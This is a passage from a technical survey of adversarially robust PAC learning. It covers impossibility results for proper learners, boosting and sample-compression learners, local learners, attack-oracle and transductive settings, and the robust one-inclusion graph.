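The vote succeeds because the predictors err on different perturbations. After the learner has seen x_1 and x_2, three of the six predictors that fit are vulnerable on x_3, but each at a different point of U(x_3). An adversary facing a single predictor can find and use its weak point. To beat a vote of all six, the adversary would need a single perturbation that fools at least half of them, and no perturbation fools more than one. Montasser built the 2026 analysis of voting on this difference between predictors that each have their own weak point and predictors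 that share one. The 2019 paper already contained an improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension, based on a more elaborate voting method called boosting.

An improper learner needs no data for this class. Predictors in H output -1 only at isolated points, so none of them can label a whole ball -1. Every robustly realizable distribution therefore has only positive labels, and always predicting +1 gives zero robust risk, which a proper learner cannot match with any number of examples.

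Whether a learner is proper depends on the class it is compared with. If we add the constant predictor +1 to H, a proper learner can output it. The theorem thus applies to learners that must choose their predictor from the same class they are compared with. Allowing predictors outside that class can remove the obstacle without making the standard harder to meet.

Learning with tolerance is an easier goal, in which the learner has to withstand only U, while the predictors in H that it is compared with have to withstand a larger perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that fully proper learning is still impossible in general, even at VC dimension 1. This is because, in the construction above, if the inputs are far enough apart that the larger sets do not overlap either, the perfect predictor stays perfect under the larger sets, so the easier goal does not help the learner.

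A small departure from H is enough in this setting. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives an "almost proper" learner, whose output is similar to a predictor in H but need not belong to H. Its sample complexity is linear in the VC dimension.

### Regularisers that depend on the test point

Regularisation can be improper if the penalty depends on the test point. A local regulariser assigns a score ψ(h, z) to each predictor h at each point z. To label z, the learner uses the predictor with the lowest score at z among those that fit the training data. The learner can use different predictors at different points, so the combined predictor need not belong to H. Dughmi motivates this by noting that one predictor may be simple in one region and complicated in another, while a second has the reverse pattern.

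The impossibility theorem does not apply to such rules, and one of them learns the 2019 class. Let ψ(h, z) be 1 if h(z) = -1 and 0 if h(z) = +1. The perfect predictor always fits the training data, and it outputs +1 on every allowed perturbation of every input that can occur. So at each of these points, some predictor that fits the data has score 0, and the learner outputs +1, which is correct.

This does not settle whether some local regulariser works for every class of finite VC dimension and every U. The closest evidence comes from multiclass learning, which allows more than two labels and possibly infinitely many. As Dughmi explains, ERM and all other proper learners can fail there too, even on classes that some improper learner can learn. Asilis and colleagues found a near-optimal learner for that setting that uses a local regulariser, but it first has to learn the regulariser from unlabelled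 data. Whether a regulariser fixed in advance would be enough remained open until July 2026.

*Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, 2026) proves the claim in its title with a counterexample that can be described as a sports contest among q players. Each input is a table that records who won the single match between each pair of players. Each predictor corresponds to one pair and labels each table with the winner of that pair's match.

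This class is easy to learn, because about log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough whatever the number of players. Each predictor outputs only the names of its two players, so once both names have appeared among the labels, the learner can identify the pair. If only one name has appeared, the other is probably rare, and the learner can always predict the name it has seen.

A local regulariser fails because its ranking of the pairs for each table is fixed before any training data arrives. Suppose the true pair is u and v, and v wins their match in every table that can occur, while all other results are coin flips. Every label is then v. A rival pair of v and another player w fits n examples if v beat w in all n tables, which has probability 2^(-n). With about 2^n players, a few such rivals often fit all the examples. In a new table, a rival gives the wrong answer if v lost to w. The ranking should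 therefore put the matches that v won ahead of those that v lost, and it should do the same for every other player, since any of them could be the label.

No ranking can do this when three players beat each other in a circle. If v beat u, w beat v and u beat w, then the u–v match must come before the v–w match for v, the v–w match before the w–u match for w, and the w–u match before the u–v match for u. In a random table, a quarter of all triples form such a circle. The training data can only remove rivals from the ranking, not reorder those that remain. Hou deduced that every local regulariser has an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%, for some true pair at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

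Hou's theorem does not cover regularisers that may depend on unlabelled data, such as the one in Asilis and colleagues' learner. It also concerns ordinary errors with an unlimited number of possible labels, so it does not directly apply to robust learning with two labels. No published result appears to settle the robust case.

### Limits of the theorem

The bad distribution in the 2019 theorem depends on the sample size. For any fixed distribution, a proper learner can succeed eventually. The class H is countable, so we can number its predictors and always output the first one that fits the training data. Every predictor numbered before the first one with zero robust risk will eventually err on a training example, and from then on the output has zero robust risk. This rule in effect penalises predictors that come late in the numbering. But the number of examples it needs has no upper limit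 across distributions, so the learner cannot know in advance how much data to collect.

Failure at every sample size also requires perturbation sets without a common limit on their size. To defeat learners with n examples, the construction must give each of its 3n inputs C(3n - 1, n - 1) private points, which is 5 for n = 2 and about 10 million for n = 10. If U(x) has at most k members, the construction works only up to a sample size of order log k. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size proper learners need must sometimes include a factor of log k, whatever the VC dimension. The earlier upper bound for robust ERM, with v of order d log k, grows with k in the same way.

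For digital images, log k is large. The perturbation sets in the earlier CIFAR-10 example are large enough for the construction with n = 4,500, so there is a class of VC dimension 1 on such images that no proper learner can reliably learn from 4,500 examples. Its predictors are wrong only at single, scattered images, and nobody would choose such a class for a real task.

Many useful classes, such as halfspaces under norm-bounded perturbations, avoid this failure. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition on H under which proper learning works for every perturbation set.

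For neural networks, the theorem establishes only a possibility. Proper learning cannot fail at every sample size for a fixed architecture with fixed-precision weights, because such an architecture defines a finite class. With 10 million weights of 32 bits each, the class has at most 2^320,000,000 predictors, so its robust loss class cannot shatter more than 320 million examples. This limit is far too large to be a practical guarantee, and proper learners could still need much more data than improper ones. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether such a gap exists for any neural network class of practical interest, such as one with a specific architecture and bounded weights.

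## The first learner for every class of finite VC dimension (2019)

In the same 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation set. Their learner outputs a majority vote of predictors in H. Any three different predictors would work in the six-input class, but in a general class many predictors may be wrong on the same input, so the learner has to choose carefully which predictors to include.

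The vote must be right on every perturbation of every training example and also do well on new examples. Montasser and colleagues relied on sample compression instead of uniform convergence over H because v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, may be infinite.

### Sample compression

A sample compression scheme selects a few training examples from which a fixed rule can rebuild a predictor that fits the whole sample. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane. At most four of the positive examples, one for each side, determine the smallest rectangle around all of them. Those examples are enough to redraw the rectangle, which labels the rest of the sample correctly no matter how many examples it contains.

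Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that such a predictor also does well on new data. Their proof works for robust loss with almost no change. Fix k positions in the sample, such as the 3rd, 8th, 20th and 41st when k = 4. The rebuilt predictor depends only on the examples at those positions, so the other n - k examples serve as a fresh test set. If the predictor's robust risk is above ε, it makes no robust error on the test set with probability at most

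(1 - ε)^(n - k) ≤ e^(-ε(n - k)).

There are n^k ways to choose k positions in order, allowing repeats. The probability that any of them yields a predictor with no robust errors on the sample but robust risk above ε is therefore at most n^k e^(-ε(n - k)). This equals δ when

ε = (k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n - k).

So if k is small compared with n, the robust risk is at most about k log(n)/n. For the rectangle, with k = 4, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a robust risk of at most 3.2%.

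The proof compares only n^k predictors, however large H is, so v does not appear in the bound. The adversary does not change this, because a given predictor still counts as either right or wrong on each clean example.

The rebuilt predictor cannot always belong to H. If some fixed k were enough to rebuild a robustly correct predictor in H from every robustly realizable sample, the formula would imply that the class in the impossibility theorem has a proper learner, which that theorem rules out.

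### A pool of predictors and an inflated training set

The learner modifies a scheme from Moran and Yehudayoff's *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), which was the first paper to prove that every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Their scheme also outputs a majority vote, but it guarantees correct labels only at the training inputs. Montasser and colleagues extended the guarantee to all allowed perturbations of those inputs.

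The learner first runs robust ERM on every subset of r training examples, where r is a fixed number of order d. This produces a pool of at most C(n, r) predictors. Each predictor is robustly correct on the r examples it was trained on but may be wrong on all the others.

Next, the learner inflates the training set by replacing each example (x_i, y_i) with all the pairs (z, y_i) for z in U(x_i). A vote that labels the whole inflated set correctly makes no robust error on the original sample. On robustly realizable data, some predictor in H labels every pair correctly, so no point has two different labels, even where perturbation sets overlap.

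The inflated set is usually infinite, but boosting, the procedure that picks the voters, needs a finite list. The learner therefore groups the perturbed points by which predictors in the pool mislabel them. Any vote among predictors in the pool is either right on every point in a group or wrong on all of them, so one point from each group is enough.

Suppose that the sample from the six-input class consists of x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4, and that r = 2. For each of the six pairs of examples, robust ERM might return the predictor that errs on the other two, which would put six different predictors in the pool. The inflated set consists of four whole balls, which contain infinitely many points. No more than one predictor errs on any point, so there are only seven patterns, one for each predictor that errs alone and one for the points that all six label correctly. One representative of each pattern,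 seven in total, can therefore replace all the points in the inflated set.

Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns in general. Here the predictors in the pool take the place of the points, and the perturbed inputs take the place of the hypotheses, so the dimension in the lemma is d*. A pool of p predictors, with p ≥ d*, has at most (ep/d*)^(d*) patterns. As p is at most (en/r)^r, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most of order

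d d* log(n/d).

### Boosting until every representative has a clear majority

Boosting combines many mediocre predictors into a good vote. The version used here starts with equal weights on all M representatives. In each round, it picks a predictor from the pool whose errors carry less than a third of the total weight. It then multiplies the weight of each representative that the predictor labels correctly by e^(-2α), where α is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A representative that the chosen predictors keep getting wrong gains weight until the next predictor chosen has to label it correctly.

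After T rounds, the share of chosen predictors that are right is, at every representative, at least

2/3 - (2/3)α - ln(M)/(2αT).

With α = 1/12 and T = 108 ln M, this is 5/9. The majority is correct at every representative, and therefore on the whole inflated set.

All this assumes that the pool always contains a predictor with weighted error below 1/3, which the subset size r ensures. By ordinary learning theory, for a suitable r of order d and any weights, there are r representatives such that every predictor in H that labels them correctly has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these representatives is a perturbation of some training example, so some subset of r training examples has all of them among its perturbations. The learner ran robust ERM on every subset of size r, so the pool contains the predictor it returned for this one. That predictor is correct on all perturbations of the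 subset's examples, including the r representatives, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

This step also keeps perturbed points out of the compressed description. Each voter is the output of robust ERM on r clean training examples, so those examples are enough to rebuild it. (The robust ERM rule has to be deterministic, or the same examples could produce a different predictor the second time.)

### Thinning the vote

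At this point the vote has T members, and rebuilding it takes rT training examples. Because T is of order log M, that is on the order of

d² d* log(n/d)

examples. The compression argument already gives a finite sample complexity with this number, but most of the voters are unnecessary.

Moran and Yehudayoff had shown how to remove them. Their method draws voters at random from the T predictors, with replacement. At any single input, the share of correct voters in the draw will probably be close to the share in the full vote, but it has to be close at all inputs at once. Treating the representatives one by one would require a number of voters that grows with log M, and therefore with n. The dual VC dimension d* gives a better bound. By uniform convergence with the roles of predictors and inputs swapped, on the order of d* voters are enough for the two shares to differ by less than 1/18 at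 every input simultaneously.

The full vote has at least 5/9 of its members right at each representative, so the thinned vote has more than

5/9 - 1/18 = 1/2.

It therefore still makes no robust error on the training set. A random draw succeeds with positive probability, so a good selection exists, and the learner can search for one by a fixed rule.

### The sample complexity and the factor d*

The final vote has on the order of d* members, each built from on the order of d examples, so the compression size k is of order d d*. Putting this into the compression bound and solving for n, Montasser and colleagues obtained a sample complexity of order

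(d d* log(d d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The dual VC dimension d* appears at two stages of the construction, but it enters the sample complexity only through the thinning step. When the learner sorts the perturbed points, d* limits the number of representatives and hence the number of boosting rounds. More representatives would mean more rounds and more computation, but thinning would still reduce the vote to the same size. The sample complexity has a factor of d* because the size of the final vote depends on d*, and the compression argument adds up the training examples behind all the voters.

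When d = 10, the dual dimension d* can be as large as 2,047. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound d d*/ε is then about two million examples, compared with d/ε = 1,000 for ordinary learning. With d = 20, the figures are about four billion and 2,000. The gap is much smaller for classes with a small dual dimension. For halfspaces with d = 10, d* is also 10, and the bound is about 10,000 examples.

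The bound holds for every U, including balls with infinitely many points. If U(x) has a limited number of points, the learner can skip the sorting and boost directly on the inflated set. The compression size is then of order d times the logarithm of the total number of perturbed points, with no factor of d*. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could match this logarithmic dependence on the number of perturbations. The counting argument for v, described earlier, shows that robust ERM, a proper learner, matches it.

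### Running cost

The 2019 paper acknowledges that its learner might not be practical. The learner makes about n^d oracle calls (runs of robust ERM), one for each subset in the pool. Storing and updating the boosting weights takes about n^(d d*) further time and memory.

These numbers are impractically large even for small classes. With d = 10, two million examples and subsets of size 10, building the pool takes more than 10^56 oracle calls. If d* is 2,047, the bound on the number of representatives has over 120,000 digits. The oracle calls could run in parallel, but the boosting rounds could not, because each round's weights depend on the predictors chosen in earlier rounds. Montasser later cut the number of oracle calls to order d* and proved that no learner restricted to such calls can do better in general.

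Montasser and colleagues asked whether polynomially many oracle calls and polynomial additional computation would be enough, and whether access to a non-robust learner might suffice. They also recommended that practitioners try improper methods such as bagging.

### From the realizable to the agnostic setting

The learner described so far requires robustly realizable data. Without such data, H may contain no predictor that fits the sample, and boosting can stop making progress. Montasser and colleagues handled this case by adapting a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff devised in 2016 for ordinary learning.

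The learner first runs robust ERM on the whole sample and discards the examples on which its output makes a robust error. Because robust ERM makes as few such errors as possible, the remaining examples form a largest robustly realizable subset, S'.

The second step is to boost on S', using a learner for the realizable setting to produce the predictors that vote. Let n_0 be the number of examples this learner needs to reach robust risk 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. For any weights on S', training the learner on n_0 examples drawn according to those weights will probably give a predictor whose weighted robust error is at most 1/3, so some sequence of n_0 examples in S' must give such a predictor. Boosting now counts a predictor as right on an example only if it is right on every perturbation of that example. The weights are on the clean examples, so there is no need to inflate the training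 set.

After about 48 ln n rounds, on each example in S', more than half of the chosen predictors are robustly correct, so their majority vote is robustly correct on all of S'. The vote can make robust errors only on the discarded examples, so it makes no more robust errors on the full sample than the best predictor in H does. If the realizable learner is the one described above, the result is a majority vote of majority votes.

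The new vote is a function of about n_0 log n training examples, so compression applies again. Its training error may be above zero, however, and the argument has to show that training error and robust risk are close, which takes more data than ruling out a bad predictor with no errors. The excess robust risk is at most of order

√((n_0 log² n + log(1/δ)) / n),

which corresponds to a sample complexity of order

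(n_0 log²(n_0/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

For the 2019 learner, n_0 is of order d d* log(d d*). With d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to about 205 million examples, compared with 100,000 for ordinary agnostic learning.

Since the 2019 learner is a compression scheme, one could also run it directly on S', as Cai and colleagues note for ordinary compression. But boosting works with any realizable learner, even one that does not compress its data, which is why Montasser reused the reduction in 2026. Each use of the reduction adds logarithmic factors, and Hanneke and Shaeiri needed a different method to avoid them.

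### Can the dependence on d be linear?

The 2019 bound can be exponential in d because d* can be. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a better analysis of their learner, or a different improper learner, could make the dependence on d linear.

There was some reason to expect a better bound, since this one is the same even when U(x) = {x}, where plain ERM needs far fewer examples. In that case the factor d* comes from the method of proof, but nobody had shown that it was avoidable for harder perturbation sets.

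The authors hoped that progress on ordinary sample compression might help. Floyd and Warmuth had conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size is of order d. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme can be exponentially larger because, like the robust learner, it stores a separate set of examples for each of about d* voters.

Cai and colleagues removed the exponential in November 2026 with a scheme of order d² log² d examples, although the linear conjecture remains open. Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. The scheme stores a set of unlabelled points instead of listing the voters one by one. For each way that H can label these points, the first matching predictor in a fixed ordering of H becomes a voter. Sauer's lemma limits the number of voters, and a small set of labelled examples sets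 their weights.

This does not carry over directly to robust learning. The points stored from an inflated training set would be perturbations, and a clean example x_i does not determine which point of U(x_i) the scheme stored. The 2019 learner avoids this problem because robust ERM covers all of U(x_i) at once, but it has to store the examples used to train each voter. In August 2026, before the new scheme appeared, Montasser proved a linear bound for robust learning by bagging robust ERMs, without using compression.

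## Why perturbations of the training examples may not be enough (2022)

The impossibility theorem for proper learners does not apply to the 2019 boosting learner, but like adversarial training, this learner uses the perturbation set only at the training inputs. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues proved that this limitation can also make learning fail at every sample size, although their proof uses a class of infinite VC dimension.

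### Local learners

A local learner receives a list of triples

(x_1, y_1, U(x_1)), ..., (x_n, y_n, U(x_n))

and outputs a predictor. It may know H completely, and its output need not belong to H. It does not know U(x) for any input x outside the training set.

Adversarial training is local because it searches only for perturbations of training images. The 2019 learner is local too, because its robust ERM runs and its boosting use only the training examples and their perturbations. In general, any learner that uses U only to run robust ERM on training examples is local.

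Knowing only the perturbations of the training examples can be a limitation when U(x) varies irregularly from one example to another. If vandals can put stickers on low traffic signs but cannot reach high ones, the learner can infer little about the perturbations of one sign from those of another. This limitation hardly seems to matter under the pixel rule, where U(x) has the same shape around every image and one training example is enough to guess the rest, but a theory that covers every U cannot assume such regularity.

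Randomised smoothing is a practical non-local method. To label a test input z, it draws random points around z, applies a trained predictor f to each and outputs the most common label. The designer chooses the distribution of these points to suit the perturbation set U. For example, if the adversary can move an image by a limited Euclidean distance, the points come from a Gaussian centred at z. Montasser and colleagues count the method as non-local because it uses U at prediction time, including at inputs far from any training example.

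### Pairs of inputs with a middle point

The construction in the 2022 theorem has infinitely many pairs of inputs, a_i and b_i, and each pair has a middle point z_i. Every predictor in H labels a_i as +1 and b_i as -1. For every way of labelling z_1, z_2, ..., H contains a predictor that labels them that way.

In each pair, the adversary can move exactly one of the two inputs to the middle point, and a fair coin flip decides which:

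- heads: U(a_i) = {a_i, z_i} and U(b_i) = {b_i}
- tails: U(a_i) = {a_i} and U(b_i) = {b_i, z_i}

A robust predictor must label z_i as +1 after heads and -1 after tails. For any outcome of the coin flips, some predictor in H does this for every pair. All predictors in H label each training example the same way, so these labels give the learner no information. The learner only has to find out which side each middle point belongs to.

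For sample size n, let the distribution be uniform on the 6n inputs in the first 3n pairs, with their correct labels. The n training examples come from at most n different pairs, so at least 2n pairs are unseen. These unseen pairs have at least two thirds of the probability.

A local learner has no information about the coin flip for an unseen pair, so it labels the middle point wrongly with probability 1/2. A wrong label causes a robust error on only one input of the pair, the one that the adversary can move to z_i. If the test example comes from an unseen pair, the learner therefore errs with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its expected robust risk is at least

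2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

With n = 2, for instance, there are six pairs and twelve inputs. At least four pairs are unseen, and the learner mislabels the middle points of at least two of them on average. Each mistake adds 1/12 to the robust risk, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/6.

This figure is an average over the coin flips, so at least one outcome of the flips gives a fixed perturbation set for which the expected robust risk is at least 1/6. Spreading the distribution over more pairs raises the bound towards 1/4. A learner can achieve 1/4 on these distributions by guessing every middle label at random.

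The theorem shows that every local learner fails for some perturbation set U, but which U depends on the learner. For any particular U, some local learner does well because its built-in guesses happen to match U.

### What a learner gains from knowing U

A learner that knows U can avoid robust errors on every pair without any training examples. It labels each middle point z_i as +1 if z_i is in U(a_i) and -1 if z_i is in U(b_i), and it labels a_i and b_i as every predictor in H does.

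This would not be enough if the middle points z_i could also occur as unperturbed inputs. Montasser and colleagues prevent that case by setting U(z_i) = {a_i, b_i, z_i}. Every predictor in H gives a_i and b_i opposite labels, so none is robustly correct on z_i, and a robustly realizable distribution must give z_i probability zero.

The informed learner is proper because its output belongs to H. The two theorems describe separate obstacles. In the 2019 theorem, a proper learner fails even with full knowledge of U, whereas here a learner without that knowledge fails even if it may output any predictor.

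Whether access to U at test time helps depends on which part of U the learner uses. In this construction, U(z_i) is the same set whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a method that labels z_i by sampling from U(z_i), as in randomised smoothing, would get no information about the correct label. The learner needs to know which inputs the adversary could have turned into z_i. The graph-based learner in the same paper uses this information for any H and U.

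### Classes of finite VC dimension

The class in the construction shatters the infinite set of middle points, so its VC dimension is infinite. For a class of finite VC dimension, local learners cannot all fail at every sample size, because the 2019 learner is local and succeeds for every U.

Local learners can still need far more data than necessary. Keeping only the first d pairs gives a class of VC dimension d. By the same counting argument, for any local learner with at most d/3 examples, there is a U on which its expected robust risk is at least 1/6. With d = 300, 100 examples are not enough to guarantee an expected robust risk below 1/6, while the informed learner still needs none. If we add one more pair and give it most of the probability, as in the lower bound for ordinary learning, a local learner needs on the order of d/ε examples.

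Ordinary learning can need that many examples too. The construction therefore shows that local learners are not optimal for a given pair (H, U), but it does not show that they fall short of the best guarantee that depends only on d. In 2022, the worst-case number of examples that local learners need was known only to lie between order d/ε and the 2019 bound of roughly d d*/ε. Bagging, which is also local, was shown in 2026 to need only order d/ε, so that is the right order.

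### Learning from attacks when U is unknown

A local learner receives the full set U(x_i) for each training example, but often nobody can write this set down, for example if it should contain every image that a person could not tell apart from x_i. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that can access U only through attacks.

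In their main model, the learner can give a perfect attack oracle a predictor and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that no allowed perturbation fools the predictor or returns one that does. Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is learnable with this oracle for every U exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite.

The Littlestone dimension L comes from online learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. L is the smallest bound on the total number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee, provided that some predictor in H is always right. It is at least the VC dimension d and can be much larger. A class of N thresholds has d = 1, but L is about log2 N, because an adversary can choose the inputs so that each mistake rules out only half of the remaining thresholds. For all thresholds on the real line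 L is infinite, so a finite VC dimension does not guarantee a finite bound on mistakes in online learning.

The simplest of their algorithms turns an online learner into a robust one. It goes through the training set and asks the oracle about each example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack z on (x_i, y_i), the algorithm gives (z, y_i) to the online learner as a new mistake. It stops after a complete pass without a successful attack. The online learner makes at most L mistakes, so there are at most L + 1 passes, and the final predictor has no robust errors on the training set. The predictor depends only on the few examples that led to updates, so a compression argument bounds its robust risk. The algorithm needs on the order of

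(L + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, and about L queries for each of them.

Montasser and colleagues also used this procedure in place of robust ERM in the 2019 boosting learner. This removed L from the sample complexity, which became d d*²/ε up to logarithmic factors, but the number of queries grew exponentially with d and d*. Montasser later used bagging to reduce the number of queries to L times a polynomial in d and d*.

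No algorithm can eliminate the dependence on L altogether. For N thresholds, a learner needs on the order of log N queries even if it knows the distribution of the data. The proof uses the thresholds to define a family of possible perturbation sets, and the learner has to identify the actual one. An ordinary PAC learner is also a poor substitute for the online learner. According to *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), a method that combines such a learner with this kind of oracle cannot in general avoid complexity that grows linearly with the number of perturbations.

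Montasser and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for real attacks such as PGD, which are imperfect. Their algorithm keeps updating its predictor until one withstands enough attacks in a row. In the realizable setting, on the order of L log(L/δ)/ε examples and attacks suffice to ensure that the same attacker succeeds on at most a fraction ε of future examples, though a stronger attacker may succeed much more often.

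A learner that can keep updating after release can also cope with attackers that change. Each successful attack counts as a mistake by the online learner, so attackers can succeed at most L times in total. This bound holds only if the learner finds out the true label after each attack and some predictor in H is robustly correct throughout.

### When the perturbed test inputs arrive in advance

In transductive learning, the learner receives a batch of test inputs along with the training set and has to label only those inputs. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) adds an adversary to this setting. The adversary knows the learner, sees all n training examples and all n test inputs, and replaces every test input with a perturbation. The learner sees all n perturbed inputs before it labels any of them.

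Their guarantee assumes that some predictor in H is robust to a larger perturbation set, which contains every input that shares a perturbation with x. If U(x) is a ball of radius ρ, the larger set is the ball of radius 2ρ. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 - δ, the fraction of test inputs that the learner mislabels is at most

(d log2(2n) + log2(1/δ)) / n.

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.5%. The bound is nearly linear in d, unlike the 2019 bound for the usual setting.

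The learner is simple and proper. For each input, it considers all the originals that the adversary could have perturbed into it. It then picks any predictor in H that correctly labels all possible originals of each training input and gives each test input the same label as all of its possible originals. The guarantee therefore holds even if the adversary also perturbs the training inputs, as long as their labels are correct.

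The true original of a perturbed test input is one of its possible originals, so the chosen predictor gives the input and its true original the same label. If it mislabels the input, it also mislabels the original. This reduces the problem to errors on 2n independent draws, which H can label in at most about (2n)^d ways by Sauer's lemma. If a labelling makes at least εn errors, a random split of the draws puts all the errors in the test half with probability at most 2^(-εn). Setting (2n)^d × 2^(-εn) equal to δ gives the bound.

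The assumption about the larger set is restrictive. It fails in the 2022 construction, for example, where z_i shares a perturbation with both a_i and b_i, so a predictor robust to the larger set would have to give z_i both labels. When no predictor in H is perfectly robust to the larger set, the guarantee is weaker than usual, and the learner's error is at most about twice the best robust risk against the larger set, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

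In ordinary learning, a transductive learner can be converted into one that outputs a predictor. To label a new input, the converted learner adds it to a batch of held-back training inputs and runs the transductive learner on that batch. Montasser and colleagues explain why this breaks down with an adversary. The transductive guarantee limits the average error over a batch in which the adversary has to perturb every input, so it allows a few errors. After the conversion, only the error on the new input matters, and the adversary, which knows which input is new, may be able to make it one of those few errors every time.

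## A minimax optimal learner built from a graph of datasets (2022)

In 2022, Montasser and colleagues proposed a learner that fixes its predictions for every possible dataset and perturbation before it receives any data. It extends an algorithm for ordinary learning from *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994).

### The classical one-inclusion graph

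Suppose a learner has n - 1 labelled examples and one test input, so n inputs in total. The one-inclusion graph has one vertex for each way that predictors in H label these n inputs. Two vertices share an edge if their labellings differ at exactly one input. For thresholds and three inputs in increasing order, the graph is a path with four vertices:

(- - -), (- - +), (- + +), (+ + +).

The learner has n - 1 of the labels, so at most two vertices fit its data. If only one fits, the learner predicts the label that vertex gives the test input. If two fit, they differ only at the test input, so an edge joins them. An orientation gives every edge a direction, and the learner predicts the label given by the vertex the edge points to.

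Let v be the true labelling, and suppose we hold out each input in turn. The learner is wrong on an input exactly when the edge at v that changes this input's label points away from v. The number of leave-one-out errors is therefore the out-degree of v, the number of edges pointing away from it. If no vertex has out-degree above k, the leave-one-out argument gives an expected risk of at most k/n after n - 1 examples. If we point every edge in the threshold graph towards the labelling with fewer positives, every out-degree is at most 1, so the expected risk after two examples is at most 1/3.

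Haussler and colleagues proved that every such graph has an orientation with out-degree at most d, which gives the bound d/n. One proof starts by counting edges using Haussler's shifting method, which Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein present in *Shifting, One-Inclusion Mistake Bounds and Tight Multiclass Expected Risk Bounds*. Shifting takes one of the n inputs and changes its label from + to - in every labelling, except where the result is already in the set. It repeats this for all inputs until nothing changes. Shifting keeps the number of labellings the same, never reduces the number of edges and never raises the VC dimension.

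In the final set, changing any + to - gives another labelling in the set. If a labelling has k pluses, the set contains all 2^k labellings of those k inputs, so k is at most d. Each edge joins a labelling to one with one fewer plus. If we assign each edge to the labelling with more pluses, each labelling is assigned at most d edges.

Intervals on three inputs produce seven labellings, all except (+ - +), and the graph has nine edges. Shifting changes only (+ + +), which becomes (+ - +). The graph still has nine edges, below the limit of 2 × 7 = 14.

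The same limit applies to any subset of the vertices, since removing labellings cannot raise the VC dimension. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) cites a theorem of Alon and Tarsi that relates the smallest possible maximum out-degree to the largest ratio of edges to vertices in any subgraph. If that ratio never exceeds d, the edges can be oriented so that every vertex has out-degree at most d.

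Rubinstein and colleagues lowered the bound d/n slightly for small samples, and *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proved that d/n is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1.

### Why the classical graph fails against an adversary

The classical argument counts all n leave-one-out errors at one vertex of one graph. This works because the n inputs are the same no matter which one is held out. An adversary who replaces the held-out input changes the set of inputs, and therefore the graph.

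For example, let H contain the predictor that answers -1 everywhere and, for each point p, the predictor that answers +1 only at p. This class has VC dimension 1. Take n negative examples x_1, ..., x_n, and suppose the adversary can replace each x_i with another point z_i. When the learner is tested on z_i, it builds a graph on z_i and the other n - 1 training inputs. The all-negative labelling has n edges in this graph, and one of them may point away from it. If that is the edge for z_i, the learner wrongly answers +1 at z_i.

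The same can happen in all n graphs, so the learner can make a robust error in all n tests even though each graph respects the out-degree limit of 1. A single example can also cause a robust error, because two perturbations z and z' of the same input lead to two graphs whose orientations may give z and z' different labels, one of which must be wrong.

Other researchers had already adapted the classical graph to partial classes, whose predictors may leave some inputs unlabelled. Robust realizability can be expressed using partial classes, but Montasser and colleagues point out that a learner for these classes is guaranteed to make few errors only on clean inputs drawn from the distribution, not on perturbations of them.

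### The global one-inclusion graph

Montasser and colleagues replaced the many small graphs with a single large one, which depends on H, U and n but not on the training data or the test input. Its vertices are all the robustly realizable datasets of n labelled examples, where order does not matter and examples may repeat.

An edge labeled z joins two datasets if they have n - 1 examples in common, the remaining examples are (x, +1) in one and (x', -1) in the other, and z is a perturbation of both x and x'. Each such z gives a separate edge.

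An edge represents a situation in which the learner cannot deduce the correct label. It has seen the n - 1 shared examples, and the adversary shows it z. The original could have been x with label +1 or x' with label -1, and each is compatible with some predictor in H. An orientation settles each case by pointing its edge at one of the two datasets.

The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples with at least one edge pointing away from the dataset. An example may have infinitely many such edges, one for each dangerous perturbation, but it counts only once, as in the robust loss.

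If U(x) = {x}, two examples share a perturbation only if they have the same input. The global graph then splits into classical one-inclusion graphs, and the adversarial out-degree equals the ordinary out-degree.

### From an orientation to a predictor

Given a training set S of n - 1 examples and a test input z, the learner proceeds as follows.

1. It lists every robustly realizable dataset made by adding to S an example (x, +1) with z in U(x). Call this list P+.
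2. It makes the corresponding list P- from examples (x, -1).
3. If only one list has any members, it predicts the label of that list.
4. If both have members, an edge named z joins every dataset in P+ to every dataset in P-. The learner looks for a dataset to which all of these edges point, and predicts the label of the list that contains it.
5. If there is no such dataset, or if both lists are empty, it predicts +1.

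Step 4 cannot give two answers, because if P+ and P- both contained such a dataset, the edge between those two datasets would have to point both ways.

The proof that this works starts with a robustly realizable dataset v and an example (x_i, y_i) held out from it. Suppose that no edge for this example points away from v. Whatever z the adversary chooses from U(x_i), v is on the list for the correct label y_i, because adding (x_i, y_i) back to the training set gives v. No edge for the example points away from v, so all edges named z between v and the other list point to v. The learner therefore predicts y_i for every z in U(x_i).

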